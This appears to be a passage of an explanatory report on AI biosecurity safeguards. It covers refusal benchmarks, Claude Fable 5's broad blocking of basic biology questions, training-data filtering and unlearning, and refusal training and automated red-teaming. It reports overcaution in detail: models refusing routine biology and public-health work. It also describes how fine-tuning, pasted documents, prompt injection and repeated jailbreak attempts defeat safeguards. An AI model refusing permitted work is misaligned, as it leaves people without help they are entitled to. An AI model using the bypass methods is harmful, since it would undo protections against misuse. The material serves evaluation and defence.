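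Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, running each combination three times per task. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Claude Opus models refused the most of both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards, so refusing at random would have separated the two better on these tasks.

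The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across configurations (0.91), and models that caught more of the hazards generally did so by refusing more of everything. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards respond to surface wording. Consistent with this, most refusals came from filters that act before the model reasons. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%.

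The benchmark's design explains some of this. The red-team tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them, so a filter sensitive to vocabulary was bound to score badly. The high correlation would also appear if developers differed in how readily their systems refuse. And concealment does not always work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological work by agents, included one prompt written to hide that its purpose was to evade DNA-order screening. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time.

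*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has a quite different design but supports the same conclusion. It contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target protein, which ranges from a harmless human one to one from a dangerous organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the resulting 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

To measure discrimination they used Youden's J, which in general is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false ones:

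J = (share of risky prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

A model that refuses everything has a J of 0, as does one that refuses nothing, and perfect separation gives a J of 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting the dual-use prompts, so the additional requests it refused seem to have been mostly lower-risk work. Half of the 18 frontier models also hedged on dual-use prompts and then helped anyway, which can't be seen from a simple count of refusals.

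The two benchmarks define a good refusal differently. RefusalBench assigns risk by the organism or toxin involved, so its riskiest tier includes designing a protein that binds to a regulated toxin. BioSecBench-Refusal classes a very similar task as routine because antivenom research involves this kind of work. A model that refused both tasks would gain credit on RefusalBench and lose it on BioSecBench-Refusal. Wintermute and colleagues accept that no single refusal profile is correct and say that an ideal agent need not always accept even their routine tasks.

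The people who decide which questions count as routine in BioSecBench-Refusal and RefusalBench have experienced refusals themselves, and they also have an interest in models that answer more of their questions. BioSecBench-Refusal comes from American Wetware and LatchBio, which advertises biosecurity tools and evaluations of frontier models (LatchBio, *Latch Biosecurity*). In May 2026, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, one of the two corresponding authors, said of using frontier AI for bioengineering that "my daily experience is one of frustration" (LatchBio, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*). Staff at Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind RefusalBench, had also met flat refusals on tasks they consider ordinary.

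LatchBio later reported that a new version of xAI's Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested that refused more than half of the concealed hazards and answered more than half of the routine tasks. Nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning. In one task, it detected that the attached file did not match a harmless cover story. If the result holds up, it is good evidence that a developer can improve both scores by having the model examine the biology. LatchBio published the result on its blog without stating who funded the test, and independent replication would help.

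False positives do more harm when a model works as an agent than in conversation. A student whose question triggers a filter can rephrase it, but an agent blocked halfway through an analysis may lose the whole job. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of being blocked by mistake, and one block ends the job, only about 60% of jobs will finish.

### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it took the broad approach further than any of these tests had. Its classifiers flagged nearly every biology query and passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with less ability in biology and looser restrictions. Because of this fallback, a false positive usually gives the user a weaker answer instead of no answer.

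*Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that journalists at The Verge quickly found how broad the first line was. In their tests, Fable 5 would not explain mitochondria, cell membranes, hay fever, asthma drugs or how mRNA vaccines work, but it answered questions about DNA and cancer. It was far less cautious in neighbouring fields, and described the use of chlorine as a chemical weapon.

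On 12 June a US export control order led Anthropic to take the model offline, and the complaints resumed when it came back at the start of July. Derya Unutmaz, a medical doctor, posted a screenshot in which Fable 5 appeared to decline a question about unanswered problems in cancer research, and called the model "as useless as before". Others could not get it to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* reproduces the model's notice, which described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

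An anonymous biologist makes a more general case in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. The biologist accuses Anthropic of making strong public claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and fears that governments will act on them. The biologist argues that if every new model had to carry Fable 5's launch restrictions, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework, and a record of interest in biology might be enough to get all of someone's queries refused. The complaint about evidence has some force, because the CB-2 decision may have rested on the judgements of only a few experts, but the prediction about regulation is speculative.

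The most serious reported harm is to public health. Digital Trends, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, writes that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. It does not say which Claude model they used. Fortune (2026) dates the first identification of hantavirus in a patient to 2 May, and AJMC's *CDC Officially Ends Hantavirus Response as Outbreak Risk Recedes* (2026) reports that the CDC closed its response on 24 June. Fable 5 was available for only about three days in that period, so the narrower safeguards on an older model are the more probable cause. In a forum thread, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an anonymous user similarly says that Claude discussed the virus but flagged the chat once the questions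 turned to developing a vaccine. The thread is weak evidence, but if the CDC account is right, even safeguards much narrower than Fable 5's can obstruct people responding to an outbreak.

Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, said at launch that the system would err towards caution and redirect legitimate questions, according to La Opinión's *Claude Fable 5 no responderá preguntas de biología básica* (2026). The company did not claim that questions about mitochondria, for instance, were dangerous. AIChief reports that a spokeswoman, Paruul Maheshwary, defended this caution as a trade-off that let customers use the model sooner. Anthropic said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

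This is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure. Programmers got the model earlier, and biologists with everyday questions were no worse off than before the launch, since they still had Opus 4.8. But it is not evidence that the broad block made anyone safer than a somewhat narrower one would have. Refusing to explain hay fever prevents no uplift when almost any other model will explain it. Those refusals happened because the classifier could not yet tell basic biology from the research Anthropic wanted to withhold.

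On 7 August Anthropic changed which biology questions its classifier blocks. Its staff had rewritten the rules that define what should be blocked, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then used those rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Students, clinicians and people asking about symptoms or laboratory results should now see far fewer of them.

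An 85% reduction means that where 100 messages used to fall back, about 15 still do. The figure does not show how many of those 15 are harmless. Anthropic also did not publish the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. It says only that it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without that miss rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the August version is better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones, whether Anthropic gave up some protection in exchange for fewer complaints, or both.

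The August revision kept the restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and requests in those fields now fall back to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The researchers who would benefit most from a stronger model therefore gained least from the revision, which mainly helped people whose questions a weaker model could already answer well. Anthropic plans to give these researchers separate access after vetting, which SecureBio also recommends for its middle tier.

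## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Developers can use the rules that govern a model's refusals to filter its training text as well, and SecureBio recommends this for the most dangerous material in BioTIER. A model learns most of its biology during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the developer deletes the relevant documents before pretraining, the model never trains on the facts in them.

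The alternative to filtering is to train on everything and then suppress part of what the model has learned. This takes much less computation, because the developer can start from a finished model. But the knowledge often remains in the parameters, and anyone who can train the model further may be able to recover it.

### Unlearning

Researchers first tried unlearning, which is cheaper than filtering the training data and alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) became the standard test of unlearning. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so that researchers can publish their results. A model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the same as guessing.

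The paper that introduced the benchmark in 2024 also introduced an unlearning method called RMU. Each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to a random list, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little usable information when a question concerns a hazardous topic.

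Unlearning can lower a model's WMDP-Bio score to chance, but the score rarely stays there. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) took models treated with several well-known unlearning methods and fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio material, excluding the test questions. None of the methods prevented the models from relearning the material once the researchers had tried enough training settings.

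*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how little training it can take to restore unlearned knowledge. NPO, a standard unlearning method, lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio to 26%, almost chance. Three passes through a small set of relearning examples raised the score to 51%, and with 60 examples it reached 63%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably survived unlearning. A newer defence held the score to 36% under the same 60-example attack, which is a real improvement, though on a very mild test.

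### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that never saw the material would be harder to tamper with. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. They designed a filter with two stages:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents that the WMDP team had collected for unlearning research. The resulting list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project. A program then searched more than 400 million training documents for these terms. It approved any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training set.
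2. A small language model, fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents, read the flagged documents. It judged whether each one really covered the target knowledge or was just ordinary biology.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the same amount as a comparison model trained on unfiltered data. The last 50 billion tokens came from a separate dataset with more scientific and instructional text.

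On the main set, the "strong" and "weak" filters both relied on keywords alone and removed 8.42% of the documents. On the final set, the strong filter again used only keywords and removed 9.36%, while the weak filter added the classifier as a second stage and removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged. If its judgements were right, the strong filter removed about as much harmless text as relevant text from that set.

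O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the WMDP-Bio benchmark before measuring the result, because a model can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on which answer it rates as most probable. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above chance. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent loss.

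O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Circuit breaking resembles RMU, but it pushes the activations for harmful text in a direction unrelated to their original one, rather than toward a random list of numbers. Without tampering, the two performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice version of the test and filtering slightly better on the other version.

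### Fine-tuning the filtered models

Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions. A company that adapts a circuit-broken model for its own harmless purposes could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the target topics. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with safeguards added after training.

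Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is still not much work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time, if the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they expect the training text to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers think comparable training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

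How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. A novice may not know which documents would be useful. A team with the expertise to assemble them faces a smaller obstacle but also needs the model less. Nobody has measured how good the collection of documents would have to be, so the estimate of tens of thousands of dollars is quite uncertain.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents with false information about the target topics. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biothreat questions. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

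### Information from outside the model

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt that was removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Pasting in a paper or letting the model search the web can therefore get around the filter without changing any parameters.

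Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards also resisted several other attacks better than models with either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this gap may matter less than it appears to, because a person who can find a document by searching could read it themselves. This argument is fair for a single fact but weaker for a long project, because a filter that removes only specialised documents leaves the model's general skill at finding and connecting papers intact. Such a filter would probably hinder a novice who needs particular facts more than it would hinder the expert teams that CB-2 describes, who can supply the documents themselves.

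The same gap could be useful to the developer of a hosted model, who could keep sensitive biology in a separate database and let the model consult it only for vetted scientists.

### Filtering larger models

Deep Ignorance used models that are small by current standards. Its unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering has a larger effect as models grow, though both used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

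Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the rest of biology. One method deleted whole documents, and another hid only the medical words and phrases in each document, so an article about farming could stay even if one sentence mentioned a disease.

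The finer method worked better at every model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, it left the model predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents deleted, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

In Rathi and Radford's tampering tests, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the medical knowledge after the finer method as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after ordinary document filtering. Deep Ignorance found a tenfold advantage for document filtering. The two experiments differ in subject, model size, the safeguard used for comparison and the definition of recovery, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the tenfold advantage may not hold in general.

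In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters on data that included virology. They too found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens with model size for the removed subjects and stays small for everything else.

Some evidence comes from a model much closer to the frontier, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the cut's effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that performs similarly on general tests but had no such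 cut. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

Halving the biology data had little effect, which is not very surprising, since important facts appear in many documents and half of the documents remained. The result doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed nearly all the documents on a narrow subject, as Deep Ignorance did.

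### What developers disclose

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers of general-purpose models had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. None had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked that it had worked. The account of gpt-oss is more specific than most, but it gives no figure for how much the reused filters removed.

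In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, using filtered text for one model in each pair. At the setting they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% expected from guessing. The absolute drop was 2.9 percentage points, and accuracy was not far above guessing even without filtering. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether it used this filter on any Claude model it released.

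The experiment also shows that choosing a filter is hard. The researchers compared six kinds of classifier on documents that language models had written for the test, and a large model following written instructions did best. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer who tests only the classifier, without training a model on the filtered data, could miss such a failure.

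Some developers filter training data for harms other than biological misuse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content before training, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. A company that says it filters "harmful content" therefore may not remove anything related to biological weapons.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Developers of specialised biology models tend to be more explicit. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new sequences. The training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

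Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested this protection with their BioRiskEval evaluations. They held back one virus species and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on related viruses. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single data-centre chip, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as the harmless sequences it had trained on. It generalised much less well across larger evolutionary distances. When the researchers held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps improved prediction only partly in one viral family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

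Another test compared Evo 2's rankings of the effects of mutations in viruses with laboratory measurements, using a correlation on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Longer fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model trained without such filtering.

A second method required no fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple formula to Evo 2's internal activations, using a small number of measured mutations, and reached a score of 0.159. They conclude that the model had acquired relevant knowledge despite the filter. However, the same method scored about 0.10 with a text model that had never trained on DNA, so the formula and its examples account for much of the performance.

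All these correlations are low. Wei, Siegel and Henderson say in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that a value of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable malicious use. BioRiskEval shows that a filtered model can do at least as well as its unfiltered peers, but those peers are not very good at the task.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a cleaner test than Wei and colleagues, who had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald's team trained protein models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model.

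These results may not apply directly to chatbots. Related viruses share much of their sequence, so a model can learn a good deal about one from another. By contrast, a fact about a laboratory method may appear in only a few documents, and a model usually can't infer it from related facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why filtering can remove scientific knowledge but seems to work poorly against general tendencies such as toxic language.

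Attackers can also get training data more easily for biological sequence models than for language models. Public databases hold millions of viral sequences, already sorted by species, while nobody offers a comparable collection of text on making weapons. Computing costs are low in both cases. If training data is what limits attackers, controlling access to it could protect both kinds of model. Maiwald and colleagues find some support for this, since their models needed examples from a viral family to perform well on it.

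### The costs of filtering

Screening the data in Deep Ignorance took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The larger drawback is that a developer has to filter before pretraining and can't properly test a new rule without training another model. Anthropic could rewrite the rules for Fable 5's classifier and apply them two months after launch, but a comparable change to a training filter would have to wait for the next model.

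Filtering out too much text is easier to fix than filtering out too little. If a filter removes too much, the developer can train the model further on the missing text, just as an attacker would. If it misses something dangerous, or if a subject is only later found to be dangerous, the developer has to rely on unlearning or on safeguards around the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

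Filtering also takes knowledge away from every user, including the vetted scientists who are supposed to get fewer restrictions. Rathi and Radford's finer method slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to the one they removed, and Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed chemistry and biology. Strengthening the safeguard can increase this loss. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with training that actively opposed medical knowledge. Aiming that training more narrowly did less damage to biology but made the model easier to tamper with. The study used medicine as a stand-in and models of about a billion parameters at most, and it does not claim that the results extend to hazardous knowledge.

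Roland and colleagues propose adding separate modules to the network and steering what it learns about each sensitive subject into its own module. After a single training run, the developer can remove the virology module for the public and keep it for approved users. In their tests, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the data. The method suits hosted models best, because a developer that publishes the weights has to leave the module out for everyone.

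A model may answer a question even when it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false answers to medical questions. These may hinder an attacker, but they could also mislead a student or a doctor, who would be better off with a refusal. Filtering whole documents made refusals harder to teach. When Rathi and Radford trained a model filtered this way to decline medical questions, it declined harmless general requests almost as often. The model trained with medical words and phrases hidden learned to distinguish the two kinds of request better than an unfiltered model did.

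## Training the model to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Developers can revise it without building a new model, which they can't do with a training-data filter, but an attacker only has to find a prompt that elicits the dangerous answer.

### From examples to written rules

Basic refusal training uses the same two stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on example replies, including refusals of harmful requests. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer has the model write its own answers and rewards the ones that raters prefer. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the example replies as teaching a general tendency towards good behaviour, while reinforcement learning gives the model malicious prompts and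 rewards safe responses.

A model that learns when to refuse from examples has to infer the developer's rules, and it may infer the wrong ones. If nearly every training prompt that mentions a toxin is paired with a refusal, the model can match those examples almost perfectly by refusing whenever the word "toxin" appears.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which it used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches the rules directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it produces training examples:

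1. The developer writes a policy for each category of sensitive request, setting out which answers are safe.
2. A reasoning model, which writes out its intermediate steps before answering, receives a prompt together with the policy and an instruction to consult it.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, judges the results and discards unsafe answers.
4. The developer trains the final model on the remaining reasoning and answers, paired with the original prompt but without the policy.

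The last step omits the policy, so the model has to learn to recall it and reason from it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing correctly.

### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment still trained models to either answer a request or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues show the problem with two requests to o3 for the same information about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Anyone who can write like an engineer, or like a scientist in the case of biology, can get past this kind of safeguard.

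OpenAI's replacement, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, focuses on the answer instead of the apparent intent behind the question. The model learns three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless question, a general answer without operational detail where the subject is restricted, and a refusal with an explanation and safer alternatives. The policy's test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, for instance through step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. If a user states a clear intention to harm someone, the model should decline to give even general information.

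During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, earning 0.1. A sound general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, earning 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it to the other two. But a slightly unsafe answer, with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7, would earn 0.63, more than any of the three. The formula discourages severe violations much more strongly than small ones, so its success depends heavily on the grader recognising which small details matter, which is difficult in virology.

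To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. Its remaining mistakes were less severe, and its safe answers were more helpful. These results are decent evidence about ordinary use but weaker evidence about attackers, because nobody was adapting the prompts to defeat these two models.

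Safe completions also make refusals harder to count, because they can look much like the replies in RefusalBench that hedged but still helped. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps a firm boundary between answering and declining, and changes only the content of refusals, steering them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Training against an automated attacker

Adversarial training is meant to prepare a model for people who try to trick it. The developer attacks the model during training and rewards it for resisting. The attacks have usually come from human red-teamers, other language models or real misuse. Wallace and colleagues point out that these collections of attacks are small, so a model can learn to resist the particular patterns in them and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

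OpenAI has therefore built an automated attacker that keeps producing new attacks. It had trained red-teaming models before, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes an earlier method that rewarded one for attacks that were both varied and successful. In the newer system, GPT-Red, the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. In each round:

1. The system picks a scenario, a defending model and a harmful goal.
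2. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, studies the responses, revises its attack and submits a final version.
3. Automated checks reject attacks that a real adversary could not have carried out.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender fails. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing its legitimate task.

Without the second half of the defender's reward, a model could defend perfectly by refusing everything. GPT-Red also faces many defenders, which keeps it from specialising in the quirks of one. As the defenders improve, it has to find new attacks, which then become training material. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red.

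Most of the published results concern prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that should carry no authority, such as text planted in a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker, also called GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts to override a developer's instructions through user messages.

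Those figures are weak evidence about biological misuse. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would use jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Wallace and colleagues also study such jailbreaks, including some on biological risks, but they describe GPT-Red as an agent trained to discover prompt injections. GPT-5.6 Sol later did very badly on a set of biology jailbreaks.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

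OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most useful public evidence on refusal training by itself. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards normally used with it.

The first test uses a fixed set of attack prompts that GPT-Red and other automated attackers generated to get past earlier GPT models. The score is the share of attacks in which the model withheld unsafe help.

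| Model | Biology, "high risk" | Biology, "severe" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% |

The jump in scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra exaggerates the progress. The older models score badly because the attackers were targeting them, and OpenAI warns that these models' scores do not represent ordinary use. The LessWrong commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* makes the same objection, that Astra gets to "move last".

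OpenAI partly answers this objection in how it designed the test. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output never entered Astra's training data. The published scores combine the two halves, but even if all of Astra's failures had occurred on the unfamiliar half, it would have resisted about 95% of those attacks in the high-risk category and 96% in the severe one. Astra has evidently learned something more general than a list of known prompts. But the unfamiliar attacker was also writing against older models and could not study Astra's replies.

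The improvement came with a small increase in needless refusals. On OpenAI's ordinary biology tests, which also leave out the other safeguards, the share of safe responses rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra on severe prompts, and from 91.1% to 97.0% on dual-use prompts. The share of harmless prompts that the model refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, an increase of about one percentage point that OpenAI calls a slight regression. SecureBio's BioTIER test of the fully safeguarded system showed the same pattern. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%, and answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

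A second jailbreak test comes closer to a real attack. Automated attackers talk with the model over several turns and change their approach in response to its answers. OpenAI scores the worst case, so the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. These attackers were not used in Astra's training and were quite different from those that were. Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI considers promising evidence that its resistance generalises, but *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* describes the worst-case pass rate as "far from 100%".

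### Repeated attempts

A model can do well in the first kind of test and poorly in the second because small failure rates add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that resists 99% of attacks would therefore fail more often than not against someone willing to spend an afternoon trying.

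Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. One reason is that some questions are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose half of an attacker's questions have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each question, the attacker has answers to only about 43% of them.

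Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chance of success varies across questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of questions that an attacker gets answered within *N* attempts is then approximately:

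1 − C × N^(−α)

Both C and α depend on the attack, the model and how success is judged, and testers can estimate them from a small trial. The larger α is, the faster the attack succeeds on the remaining questions as attempts increase. Using 100 attempts per question, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their 159 questions covered harmful requests in general. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a developer who relies on single-attempt scores can misjudge which attack to worry about.

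Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes the simple formula too optimistic. Wallace and colleagues found that, given the same number of queries, an automated attacker succeeded more often when it could build on earlier replies than when it started afresh each time. The advantage was greatest with larger numbers of queries. Jain, Hartmann and Li observe in *Adaptive Adversaries* that most safety benchmarks instead use attacks collected beforehand. In their own benchmark of attacks on agents, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn, so a test that stopped there would have made the defenders look almost unbreakable.

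The most important dependence for biological misuse is between questions, because a jailbreak that works on one may also work on others. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 questions, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If every answer requires a fresh search, the attacker will need about 2,000 attempts on average. If the first success is a universal jailbreak that also works on the other 19 questions, the average falls to about 120. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. The repeated-attempts formula gives the chance of getting a single answer, so a defender also needs to know how widely a successful method can be reused.

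### A stricter boundary for some accounts

A developer could make all of these attacks harder by having the model refuse more, but it would then refuse more legitimate requests from every user. OpenAI has tried to limit this effect to a few users by training Astra with a second, more cautious boundary that it can switch on in high-risk situations. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this boundary is meant for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and it covers a broader range of dual-use requests. OpenAI reports in the system card that Astra scored 0.977 for safe responses in biology with the stricter boundary on. That score measures only safety, not how many legitimate requests the model refuses under the stricter setting.

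The published descriptions are more specific about cybersecurity than biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that accounts the company has assessed as higher risk face refusals across a wider range of requests. This is sensible in both fields, because someone whose earlier conversations look worrying has given the developer a reason for caution that an ordinary student has not. It also makes repeated attempts harder, since an attacker who draws attention with the first 20 may face a stricter model for the next 80. But the protection depends on flagging the right accounts, and a patient attacker whose requests all resemble normal research may never be flagged.

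### Why developers do not rely on refusal alone

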